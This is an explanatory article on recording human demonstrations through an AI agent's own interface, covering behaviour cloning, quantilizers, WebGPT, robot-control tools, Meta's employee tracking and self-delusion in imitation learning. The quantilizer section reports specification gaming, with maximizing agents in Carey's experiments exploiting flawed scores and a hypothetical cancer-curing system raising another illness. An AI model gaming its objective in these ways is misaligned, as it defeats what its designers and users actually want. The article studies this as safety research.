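# Collecting human demonstrations through an AI agent's own interface

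## What are demonstrations through an agent's interface, and why collect them?

An AI agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as the text returned by a command or an image from a camera, and then chooses an action. Its action space is the set of all actions it can issue, such as a list of software commands or the joint movements of a robot arm. The agent's interface is the channel through which it receives observations and issues actions.

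Many agents learn some of their behaviour by training on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person's observations and actions during a task. One way to collect demonstrations is to have a person, called the operator, do the task using the agent's own controls. Every step the operator takes is then an action the agent can issue. Researchers have used this method for simulated robots, video games and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web through a text-only browser.

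Suppose a company asks an employee to clear old files from a server that is nearly full. She normally does this in a file manager, a program that shows folders as windows of icons. She sorts a folder by date and scans it. One old file has a colleague's name in it, so she leaves it alone. She drags the other forty to the trash, where they stay for a month in case anyone needs them.

Now suppose she does the same job through an AI agent's interface. The agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured requests that other software carries out. It has three tools: `list_files` returns the names in a folder as plain text, `read_file` returns the contents of one file, and `delete_file` permanently removes one file. She types a request, reads what comes back and types the next. The company then has a demonstration, which consists of each block of text she saw paired with the call she issued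 in reply.

The simplest way to use the recording is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. The demonstrations become a list of M pairs, each holding an observation o and the action a that followed it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this average as small as possible:

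−(1/M) Σ ln π(a | o, θ)

Here π(a | o, θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action. If the employee typed a `delete_file` call and the model gave that call a probability of 0.8, the pair adds about 0.22 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. For continuous actions such as joint angles, the usual measure is the squared distance between the model's action and the person's. Neither formula accounts for the person's reasons, so an accidental action trains the model in the same way as a deliberate one.

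### The translation problem

Recording the employee as she uses her file manager would be easier and would disturb her less, but the agent has no action for dragging a file to the trash, so someone would have to translate the drag into tool calls.

Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, a name that *DIRIGENt* (2025), a paper on robots that imitate people, traces to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn in 2002. Many robots have joints arranged so differently from a human arm's that the two can't be mapped one-to-one. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) defines the problem as finding a sequence of actions that makes the learner behave similarly to the expert, given their different bodies and a chosen measure of similarity. Behaviour cloning works if the learner and expert have similar bodies, but otherwise fails because it has no correspondence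 between them.

Even a good translation is only approximate. In *Robot Learning to Communicate through Projected Visual Abstractions* (2026), researchers had a robot hand imitate 61 target silhouettes by casting shadows. Gestures from American Sign Language suited the hand's build, and the physical robot reproduced them. The animals that human shadow puppeteers make were harder, because they often need thinner fingers and finer gaps than the robot can form. Silhouettes from videos of real animals included wings and ears, which have no counterpart on a hand, but the system still captured the overall shapes and some of the important detail. Whether that counts as success depends on what had to match. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) raises this difficulty about Nehaniv's broad definition of the problem, which doesn't specify which aspects of a behaviour must be similar and which may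 differ.

The same difficulty arises on the server. The employee dragged forty files to a trash folder from which she could retrieve them, but the agent can only delete files permanently. A converter program could turn her drag into forty `delete_file` calls, but those would be irreversible and her action was not. Her glance at the file names is harder to convert because the log of mouse movements doesn't record it, even though that was when she decided to spare her colleague's file. If the converter inserts a `read_file` call there, the recording will show her opening a file that she never opened. If it inserts nothing, the agent learns from a recording in which someone deletes forty files and skips one for no visible reason. Whoever writes the converter has to guess, and the guess enters the training data as if it were the employee's own choice.

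Some methods reduce this problem. *DIRIGENt* mentions computing the robot pose whose joints differ least from the person's, and altering human video to look like video of the robot. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing and lets the learner find its own way to reach it, though this requires heavy computation. It suits a designer who cares only about the goal, but not one who recorded people so that the agent would clear servers the way they do.

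### Putting a person at the agent's controls

Teleoperation, or controlling a real or simulated robot from a distance, avoids the translation. The operator watches the current state of the robot and its surroundings and issues a command by keyboard or joystick, and the software stores the state and command as a pair. Santana calls this perhaps the most direct form of demonstration, because the operator and the learner control the same body. For a software agent, the equivalent is a person typing the agent's tool calls.

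*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary video-game player called Alexei, who observes the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. The paper contrasts Alexei with most real agents, which are part of the world they act on. An operator is in a similar position to Alexei, but can also draw on information from outside the interface. The employee at the `list_files` prompt still remembers what the server is for and can ask a colleague.

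Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, illustrates how little effort the method can take. Carey needed human demonstrations for three simulated tasks. For the first, driving a small car out of a valley, Carey played 901 times by hand. For the second, making a one-legged robot hop, Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 runs in about four hours, without having to convert human leg movements into the robot's. For the third, a pinball game, Carey took 380 recordings from an existing collection of people playing Atari games.

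Carey's hopping task still involved some conversion. The model predicted one of three values for each joint (−1, 0 or 1), but when the agent ran, it moved each joint by the average of the predicted values. An average can fall between the three values, so the agent could make movements that appear nowhere in the data. Shared controls guarantee that an agent can repeat an operator's action, but what it does with the recording still depends on the training and the code around it.

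The larger drawback is that the interface can change how the operator works. People have no customary way of moving a one-legged robot, so the controls in the hopping task displaced no habit. But people already clear servers, with tools they know. An employee who does this through the agent's interface loses the column of dates, the ability to select forty files at once, and the trash. She might check fewer files because each check now takes a typed command, or more files because deletion is now final. The method removes the need to guess how her actions would translate into the agent's, but it changes her working conditions, and the effect of that change isn't obvious in advance.

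### Quantilizers

How much the change matters depends on how the recording is used. If the aim is to train an agent to clear disks competently, odd habits in the data may do little harm. Some designs depend more heavily on the recording. The clearest example is the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by a utility function and samples at random from the best fraction q, instead of taking the single best action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It remains more a theoretical tool than something anyone is ready to deploy.

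For example, people might have ten ways to clear the server and choose each equally often. Each way counts as one action, however many steps it takes. The utility function is the number of gigabytes freed per minute of work.

| Action | Utility |
|---|---|
| Give up without deleting anything | 0 |
| Empty the trash | 1 |
| Delete temporary files | 2 |
| Delete duplicate installers | 3 |
| Compress last year's logs | 4 |
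| Delete logs older than 90 days | 5 |
| Delete logs older than 30 days | 6 |
| Move old backups to cheaper storage | 8 |
| Check that the newest backup opens, then delete the older ones | 10 |
| Delete the older backups without checking the newest | 20 |

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer draws from the top fifth of this distribution. It always deletes the older backups, and half the time it checks the newest one first. With q = 1, it would copy people exactly, including their failures. A maximizer would take whichever available action has the highest utility, even one that isn't in the table. Deleting the company's live customer database might free hundreds of gigabytes in a minute. No one in the example clears a server that way, so the action has probability zero in the base distribution and the quantilizer never takes it.

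The case for using human behaviour as the base distribution is that people doing a task mostly respect things that utility functions leave out, usually because the people writing the functions thought them too obvious to mention. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which would make the agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer. One of its examples is a system told to cure cancer. Raising the rate of some other fatal illness would reduce cancer deaths, and a badly written utility function might score that highly, but it would be very unlikely under a base distribution drawn from human behaviour. Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's expected harm, which the utility function may fail to count, starts from the same distribution.

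Carey tried the idea on the three simulated tasks, ranking the human runs by a deliberately flawed score and training the agent by behaviour cloning on the top fraction. Agents that maximized the flawed score exploited it every time. The car, whose score rose with distance to the right, sat on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. The hopper, whose score rose with forward lean, leaned and fell over. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. On the measure the designer cared about, quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain copying of people, the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. These were small tests, and most of the protection evidently came from staying close to the human runs.

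The human runs therefore matter a good deal. MIRI concedes that the design depends strongly on how its builders specify the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a "trusted" distribution is supposed to come from. Demonstrations through the agent's interface are one answer, because they supply human choices in a form the agent can sample from directly.

### Why human examples, when agents have the skill?

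As agents improve, recordings of people become much less useful for teaching them skills. Public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

People still have some advantage over models where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may not last, since the newest models are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

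The stronger reason to collect demonstrations is that they show how people behave on the job, as well as how skilled they are. An agent can work out faster than any employee which files no program has opened for a year, but it cannot work out from the disk alone that people in this office do not delete a colleague's files without asking. A record of how people do the job contains that fact even if nobody wrote it down, so it can serve as a reference for acceptable conduct even for an agent that outperforms everyone in the record. This is a modest standard, because some employees do delete backups without checking, and the record will include such behavior as often as it occurs.

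### Three distributions

The proportion causes problems because it could come from any of three distributions of behaviour. Ordinary behaviour is what people do on a task with the tools they normally use. Interface behaviour is what people do on the same task through the agent's interface. Recorded behaviour is what the dataset contains after filtering and conversion, and a model learns only from this distribution.

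Small differences between how people act in their usual tools and how they act through the agent's interface can greatly affect a quantilizer. If the table describes ordinary behaviour, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 skips the backup check half the time. But checking a backup through the agent's interface might take a dozen tool calls, and everyone who would have checked at the file manager might skip it there. Unchecked deletion would then rise from 10% to 20% of what people do and fill the whole top fifth that the quantilizer samples from, so it would always skip the check.

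Filtering can do similar damage. Suppose operators behave exactly as they would at the file manager, but the team then discards every demonstration with a utility below 3 as a failure. Seven actions remain, each with a share of about 14%. The unchecked deletion now takes up 14 of the top 20 percentage points, so the quantilizer skips the check about 71% of the time instead of 50%.

The central question about the method is therefore whether ordinary, interface and recorded behaviour agree and, if not, where and by how much they differ. This is hard to answer because a team that collects demonstrations through an interface has the recorded behaviour and can keep the unfiltered logs, but has no matching record of ordinary behaviour in the agent's terms. To make one, the team would have to translate file-manager work into tool calls, with all the guesses that the method was meant to avoid.

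## How is a person put in the agent's place?

Engineers design an agent's controls for software to use, and few people could work them unaided. A team that wants demonstrations must therefore decide what the operator sees, how she issues each command and what gets recorded. In the arrangements closest to the agent's own interface, she issues exactly the agent's commands, while in looser ones she uses her own tools and some of her actions go unrecorded.

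### WebGPT's text browser

WebGPT is an early example, and its makers documented it in unusual detail. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe how they connected GPT-3, a language model that could only read and write text, to a simple browser so that it could research a question before answering it. At each step the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the web page and a few other details. The model had to reply with one of these commands:

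| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Search` and a query | Sends the query to the Bing search engine and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link` and a number | Opens the link with that number |
| `Find in page` and some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote` and some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| `Scrolled down` 1, 2 or 3 | Moves down by that many steps |
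| `Scrolled up` 1, 2 or 3 | Moves up by that many steps |
| `Top` | Returns to the top of the page |
| `Back` | Returns to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and moves on to writing the answer |
| `End: Nonsense` or `End: Controversial` | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

Any other reply had no effect but still counted toward a limit on the number of actions. Once browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved passages, and wrote its answer from them.

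GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, not on commands in this format, so it couldn't use the browser until people had demonstrated how. OpenAI had contractors do this in a graphical window, which was easier than typing the commands. The window displayed essentially the same information as the text given to the model, and each action a contractor took there corresponded to a command on the model's list.

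The contractors and the model also shared a cut-down version of the web. The software reduced each page to simplified text and replaced pictures with short written descriptions. It also removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten words in a row with the question. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", and these blocks stopped the model from copying answers already posted there or elsewhere. Giving the contractors the model's view of the web made their recordings usable, but it also made their research less like what they would do at home, because they couldn't look at diagrams or read forum discussions.

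Nakano and colleagues list two exceptions to the rule that people and model had the same information and actions. One concerned memory. The model retained nothing between steps and had only the summary to work from, so the software added a list of its past actions. The contractors could remember what they had done, so OpenAI left the list out of their window. But a contractor might also remember things the list wouldn't contain, such as a sentence from a page she had read ten minutes earlier and decided not to quote.

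The other exception was scrolling. The model could move three steps down a page with one command, which saved actions, but people are used to scrolling one step at a time. OpenAI removed the longer scrolls from the contractors' window and merged their repeated short ones afterwards. If a contractor scrolled down three times, the dataset would show a single `Scrolled down 3`. She saw two screens on the way and could have stopped at either, but the dataset would record one decision to go past both.

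The full collection contained 6,209 demonstrations, of which 5,711 answered questions from the Reddit forum. The rest covered trivia, school science, fact-checking and questions written by people trying out the model. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours. OpenAI hired 10 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI gave them a video and a detailed instruction document, checked their work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours, and paid them by the hour instead of by the task.

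Five of these people supplied about half of all the data, which includes the demonstrations and some 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. If the demonstrations followed the same split, each of the five produced about a tenth of them on average. If one of the five tended to quote the first plausible page, that habit could appear in one demonstration out of ten. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how people in general look things up, though that may not matter much to a company that wants a competent search assistant.

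OpenAI first trained the model on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The best version of the model generated 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on the human judgements, ranked them to select the best one. Human judges preferred the selected answers to the contractors' answers 56% of the time. Both the model and the contractors had used the restricted browser, so the result doesn't show how the model would have compared with the same contractors using an ordinary one.

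Models now rarely need demonstrations to learn the format of their commands, because they can read a description of the commands instead. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave leading commercial models control of a robot arm through a short list of named moves. Without any training on the list, the models replied with a valid move more than 98% of the time. Most of this success came from the description. When the researchers replaced the names of the moves with arbitrary symbols but explained what each symbol did, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed almost as well as before. When they also removed the explanation, so that the model had to work out the symbols by trying them, it succeeded in one attempt out of 20.

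A few lines of instructions can thus do part of the job that took OpenAI's contractors 1,550 hours. Demonstrations are still useful for training small, cheap models and for recording what people choose to do. They are also easier to collect now, because much of the software that runs agents lets a person take the model's place.

### Answering the model's calls

The program that runs an agent sends each observation to a model and carries out the action in the reply. The program works the same way whoever writes the reply, so a person can write it instead.

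Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a guide to a toolkit for agents that operate computers, explains how a person can take the model's place. The developer enters `human/human` where the model's name would normally go and opens a separate window for the operator. Whenever the program would have called a model, it sends a request to that window and waits for the operator to select it and perform the next action. If the developer has named a folder for recordings, the program saves the operator's actions and the screenshots there for use in training.

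This arrangement changes less about the agent than any of the others. The task wording, tools and virtual computer stay the same, and only the decisions come from a person instead of the model. Developers can attach their own tools, so the method would also suit the employee with the nearly full server. She would receive a request to clear old files, choose `list_files`, read the result when the next request arrived, and continue until she was done, with nothing to convert afterwards.

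The demonstrator's experience would still differ from the model's, since she would use the tools through a window made for people, as WebGPT's contractors did. It would also differ from her normal work. On her own computer she can open a menu, change her mind and close it in about a second, without thinking of these as separate decisions. In the human mode, each action is a reply to a request. This may make her explore less, though the guide includes no measurements of it.

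Cua also offers a mixed mode, in which a model finds the buttons and other elements on the screen and the person decides which one to use. This is a sensible division, because a person knows which button she wants but would find it tedious to specify its position. However, the recording then depends on what the model detects as well as on the person's judgement. If the model misses a button, the operator may have no way to choose it, and someone studying the recordings later could conclude that people avoid that button.

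The guide also describes using the human mode to take over when an agent gets stuck. The program gives a person the unfinished task with an instruction to continue from there. These recordings could be useful for teaching an agent to recover from its mistakes. But they start from situations the agent created, some of which a person working alone would never have reached. If a team mixed them with complete demonstrations, the data would overstate how often people get into trouble.

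### One set of moves for a robot

Sharing an interface between a person and an AI agent has long been harder for robots than for software, because a robot arm has many joints, and steering them directly takes special equipment and practice. GUMI, a program that Chen and colleagues built for collecting robot demonstrations, avoids this difficulty by giving people and models the same small set of commands.

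The basic list has nine entries. Six move the gripper forward, back, left, right, up or down, two make it grasp or release, and the last declares the task finished. Some tasks add moves that rotate the gripper. During data collection with the real robots, each of the six directional moves covered 2 cm. Each type of robot has its own program that calculates how the joints must turn to produce the move, so the operator and the agent never control the joints directly. The program also blocks any move that would take the arm outside set limits.

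In GUMI's window, every move has a labelled control and a key. When the operator presses a key, the program stores the current camera images with the name of the move. The arm then shifts by 2 cm, and she looks at the new images and presses another key. An agent that operates computers can use the same window, and a model that reads images can skip the window and reply with the name of the move. All three methods produce the same kind of record.

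This also avoids the averaged movements of Carey's hopping agent, because a model trained on GUMI's records predicts the name of a move, and "left" and "grasp" can't be averaged. The model can still choose a listed move at a moment when no operator would have.

Matching the controls this closely makes the work strange for the person. The recorded episodes on real robots averaged about 47 steps, and most were for tasks such as putting a banana on a plate, which a person could do by hand in a second or two. The controls limit the operator and the agent equally. As with the one-legged hopper, the keyboard controls don't replace any habit the person already has, but the recordings reveal little about how people would do these tasks by hand.

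Because people and models share a vocabulary, their choices look exactly alike in the recorded data. The team collected 164 episodes (7,774 steps) on two kinds of real robot arm and another 230 episodes in simulation. Some of this data came from people at the keyboard and some from commercial models, and GUMI also lets a person interrupt a model and correct it partway through an episode. The mixture does no harm when training a robot to pick things up, but it would be a serious problem for a quantilizer that is supposed to sample from human behaviour. A team building a quantilizer would have to label every step with whoever made the decision.

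Anyone using recorded demonstrations to estimate how often operators miss has to watch for staged episodes. In 19 of the 101 episodes recorded on one of the robot arms, the gripper started slightly out of place, closed on nothing, and had to lift and try again. The researchers staged these misses to teach the model how to recover from a failed grasp, which is a reasonable way to teach it, and they trimmed the episodes to the correction itself. A miss rate calculated from these files would therefore reflect the researchers' choices.

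The team trained a small open model on these demonstrations, and it succeeded in 86% of its attempts at ten tasks on a real robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 89% using the same list of moves and no demonstrations. The team also converted the demonstrations into continuous paths for the gripper and trained two existing robot models on those, which succeeded 39% and 35% of the time. These models were built differently from the small one, so the conversion may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the case for recording people's actions in the same form the agent will use.

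### Translating each action as it happens

An operator doesn't have to learn new controls if software converts her actions while she works. *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's US patent 12,437,238, describes a method of this kind. The patent builds on earlier applications about the technology of Adept, a company that made agents for workplace software. One of these applications is titled "Adept Recorder".

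The method puts a program, called the intermediary, between the user and the application she is using. It works as follows:

1. The user clicks, scrolls or types, and the intermediary catches the action before it reaches the application.
2. The intermediary saves the state of the application at that moment, including its text and images.
3. A neural network translates the action into one or more commands that an agent could issue.
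4. The commands make the computer perform the same action on the application.
5. The intermediary adds a training example in which the saved state is the input and the commands are the correct output.

The order of the first two steps matters because applications react quickly. A click on "Delete" might close the window that contained the button. If a recorder took its screenshot after the window closed, it would pair the click with a screen that no longer showed the button, and a model trained on that pair would learn to click on empty space. Holding the action back until the state has been saved prevents this.

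The method brings back the translation problem that direct control was meant to avoid, but in a milder form. Turning one click into one command takes much less guesswork than turning an hour of mouse movements into tool calls. The replay in step 4 should also help. The application responds to the translated command, not the original click, so a bad translation would often produce a visibly wrong result while the user is still there to notice. One version of the invention lets her edit the commands. When a converter works through old logs, nobody is there to correct it. The patent's claims define the method but include no figures on how often the translation is right, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

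Other versions include notes from the user in the saved state. She can describe the task, add hints or type out her thoughts. The employee on the server could write that she is leaving one file alone because it belongs to a colleague, a reason that a log of her mouse movements would not show. Writing notes is extra work, and they only capture the reasons that she notices and thinks worth writing down.

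None of this helps if the agent has no equivalent for what the user did. Zarkesh and colleagues list clicks, hovers, scrolls, picks, text entries and filled-in forms, and an agent that operates ordinary applications can do all of them. But none of the server agent's three tools would match a drag to the trash, however well the intermediary recorded it.

### The same environment with different tools

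A person and an agent can work on the same task, on identical machines, and still have quite different interfaces. An example is Inspect, a program for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers often want to know how well people do on the tests they give to models, and UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes an Inspect mode for measuring this.

One of Inspect's examples is a hacking exercise where the aim is to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To test a person instead of a model, the researcher adds one option to the usual command. Inspect then prepares the same container, an isolated Linux system, that a model would use. Instead of starting the agent's loop, it gives the person the instructions and a way to log in. At the end, it applies the same scoring as it would to a model.

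She can then work much as she normally would. She can use her preferred code editor, or open the container in VS Code, an editor that shows the files beside the text. If the task calls for the web, she can use a browser on her own computer. She can stop the clock with `task stop` and start it again when she is ready. The researcher can also let her check the score of a possible answer before she submits it. Inspect installs these task commands for the person, and they aren't part of the model's interface.

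Letting people work outside the agent's tools makes sense for Inspect's purpose. A test that forced people to use those tools would partly measure how awkward the tools are, and the people would look less capable than they are. But the same freedom makes the sessions unreliable as demonstrations. By default, Inspect records what happens in the terminal, the text window where the person types commands. Suppose she spends twenty minutes in her browser reading about a flaw in an old program, then types the one line that exploits it. The terminal recording shows a long pause followed by the correct command. A model trained to imitate it would learn to produce the line without the reading that led to it.

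The person's instructions can also differ from the agent's. UK AISI warn that the text of a task must contain everything the person needs to know, and that many test developers put some of the guidance in the code that prompts the model, where a person who receives only the task description would never see it. The hacking exercise had this fault, and its developers had to change it before people could take the test fairly.

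If the company with the full server used this arrangement, the employee could log in to a copy of the server and clear it from her own editor, where she could see the folders. The company could measure how much space she freed and compare it with the agent's result to learn how good she is at the job. But it wouldn't get a sequence of `list_files`, `read_file` and `delete_file` calls, because she would have had no reason to make any.

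### Giving the agent the person's controls

The mismatch also disappears if the agent uses the person's tools. Many current agents, including those built with Cua, look at an ordinary screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. Such an agent could clear the server through the file manager, and the employee could demonstrate the job without changing how she works.

If the agent's interface is one that people already use, then their ordinary behaviour, at least in principle, already takes place through it. A company could record its staff at work, which would partly solve the problem that a team collecting demonstrations has no record of how people ordinarily behave through the agent's interface.

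Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that Meta began installing tracking software on its US employees' computers in April 2026. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, writes that Meta told employees in an internal memo that they could help just by doing their daily work. A spokesperson said Meta's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. According to the memo, the models had trouble with basic operations such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

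Roytburg mentions that OpenAI had reportedly asked contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other real products of their previous jobs. Unlike a recording of someone working, a finished spreadsheet doesn't show which menu its author opened first, what she tried and undid, or which figures she went back to check.

Meta's approach should have captured more of that, but a log of ordinary work isn't automatically a set of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning requires a record of what was on the screen before each action. If screenshots were taken only occasionally, many clicks would fall between them, and someone would have to work out what the employee had been looking at. The log would also omit anything done outside the approved applications. If an employee phoned a colleague about a file and then deleted it, the log would include only the deletion.

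Employees could also create gaps in the data. *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by early June staff could ask to pause the tracking, though only for half an hour at a time, and could apply for a permanent exemption, which Meta was unlikely to grant to everyone. People might naturally request a pause before dealing with a medical matter or a confidential complaint. If many did, the dataset would contain plenty of routine clicking but little of the work in which people are most careful, and an agent trained on it would have few examples of how they handle sensitive information.

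Removing the pauses would fill those gaps but would also collect more private material, and Meta had difficulty protecting what it already had. The company told Fortune in April that it had safeguards for sensitive content. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company paused the program in June after leaving sensitive data exposed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), published in September, describes the program as suspended after employees protested and a leak exposed the collected information across the company.

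A recording of someone's ordinary computer use also captures her messages, her colleagues' names and whatever else is on the screen. A company that wants to record ordinary behaviour has to either keep these details safe or remove them, and removing them changes the record, because they are part of how people really work. WebGPT's contractors ran less risk of exposing such details, since they answered questions from a public forum in a browser used only for that task.

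## Does the record pair the agent's view with the person's decision?

When a person demonstrates a task through an agent's own interface, the recorded pairs of observations and actions may not be ready for the agent to copy. The person may have acted on something that the recorded observation doesn't contain, and the recorded action may differ from what she did.

### When the person knows more than the agent sees

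Suppose the employee is clearing old files from project folders. Half the projects have finished and half are still running. She knows which are which from a weekly meeting, but `list_files` returns similar lists for both. In a finished project she deletes each old file with probability 0.9, and in a running one with probability 0.1. For simplicity, assume she decides about each file separately.

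A model trained on her recordings has only the list to go on. For the first file in a folder, it learns this probability:

P(delete) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The model averages over two cases that she told apart. In a running project, it will delete the first file half the time, whereas she would do so one time in ten. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because across both cases a deletion does follow such a list half the time.

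The model's errors get worse on the next files. In the recordings, a deletion is good evidence that the project has finished, since 90% of the folders in which she deleted the first file belonged to finished projects. She therefore also deleted the second file in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of those folders. A model whose observations include its own past actions learns this pattern.

| Files deleted so far | Chance that the project has finished, if she made the deletions | Chance that the model deletes the next file |
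|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% |

When the model runs by itself, its first deletion is effectively random and gives no information about the project. The chance that the project has finished is still 50%, but the model continues as if the person had made the deletion for a good reason.

Over three files, the model deletes everything in 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%, of folders, whether the project is running or finished. The employee empties the same share of folders overall, but nearly all of them belong to finished projects. She empties a running project's folder one time in a thousand. Anyone who compared only the totals would miss this difference and conclude that the copy was perfect.

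Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so every box opened in the recordings contains the prize. An agent trained on these recordings doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, whichever box it picked.

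The correction is a small change to the formula for updating beliefs. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. When an expert who knows θ acts, the action and its result are both evidence:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the agent chose the action without knowing θ, the middle factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the agent brought about the action. The agent can still learn from the result. If the server replies that another program is using the file, that suggests a running project no matter who asked for the deletion.

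Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best one 60% of the time. An agent that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of its three runs of 20 rounds it settled on a poor machine. With the correction, the agent found the best machine in all three runs. These six short runs only illustrate the problem, and the argument itself is mathematical.

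How much harm this does depends on what the agent can see. If every finished project's folder contained a file named `CLOSED`, the agent could tell which projects were finished. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations are that informative. Otherwise, recordings alone can't fix the problem in general. The training they propose needs an expert who watches the agent act and gives the action she would take next, and a fixed dataset doesn't include one. Once the agent deletes a file that the employee kept, her recording no longer shows what she would do next, and another recording that begins with that deletion may come from a different kind of project. In 2021 they considered this an open problem.

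Cua's takeover mode, in which a person continues an agent's unfinished task, would supply a little of what is missing, because the person's first action responds to a situation the agent created. Sharing an interface also helps, but the agent still lacks the operator's memory, as it did with WebGPT's contractors.

### Searching a house without a map

*Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually large collection of human demonstrations, which gives some idea of how much harm hidden information does in practice. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, steered a simulated robot through 3D scans of real buildings. Each opened the simulator in a web browser, read an instruction such as "Find and go to chair", and used the keyboard to move. They had the same moves as the agent: go forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt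 the camera up or down, and stop. Neither the workers nor the agent had a map.

The person's and the agent's observations didn't match exactly. Both had the colour picture from the robot's camera, but the agent also had a depth sensor, which measures distances, and a position sensor, which gave its location and heading relative to the start. The team assumed that people could judge distance and keep track of their position by eye well enough for the task.

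Here the agent had information that the person lacked, the reverse of the weekly meeting. This mismatch should do less damage, because sensor readings a worker never saw can't have influenced her choice and so don't leave it unexplained. The position sensor may even have stood in for part of her memory of where she had been.

However, the agent may not recognise what a worker recognises in the same picture. Workers could identify objects such as chairs by sight, while the agent also received labels for the objects in view from a separate vision model. In a version trained on 35,000 demonstrations, removing the labels cut success from 31.6% to 22.7%.

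The workers produced 80,217 navigation demonstrations, averaging 243 steps, and reached the object within the agent's 500-step limit in 88.9% of them. Their path efficiency averaged 39.9%. This measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, and counts a failure as zero. In buildings reserved for testing, people succeeded 93.7% of the time with an efficiency of 42.5%.

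These efficiency scores are low because the workers had to find the chair before they could walk to it. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that knew the full layout and followed the shortest path to the object. They trained one agent on 35,000 human demonstrations and another on 114,000 shortest paths, which gave both agents roughly the same number of steps to learn from.

| | Human demonstrations | Shortest paths |
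|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 243 | 67 |
| Success within 500 steps | 88.9% | 100% |
| Path efficiency | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Share of the floor area seen | 67.7% | 33.2% |
| Success of an agent trained on them | 31.6% | 4.4% |

The program was much better at the task than the workers, but its demonstrations were much worse for training the agent. It turned left in a hallway because the chair was to the left, and an agent that sees only the hallway learns an average of left and right, as in the project folders. The workers didn't know where the chair was either, so they acted on what they had seen so far, and the agent could learn from that. It also picked up their habit of stepping into a room and soon going back to the previous one. In sampled runs, the best agent trained on human data did this 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the agent trained on shortest paths and 13.8%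 for people.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information, because shortest paths also cover less of each building, so an agent that strays from them soon faces views it never saw in training. But both weaknesses come from the program's knowledge of the layout, and the gap appeared again in a second task, carrying an object to a named place. With objects in new positions, the agents succeeded at that task 17.6% and 1.9% of the time.

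Even with well-matched observations, the agent did far worse than the people it learned from. After training on 70,000 human demonstrations, it succeeded 35.4% of the time, slightly more often than the best agent trained by trial and error (34.6%).

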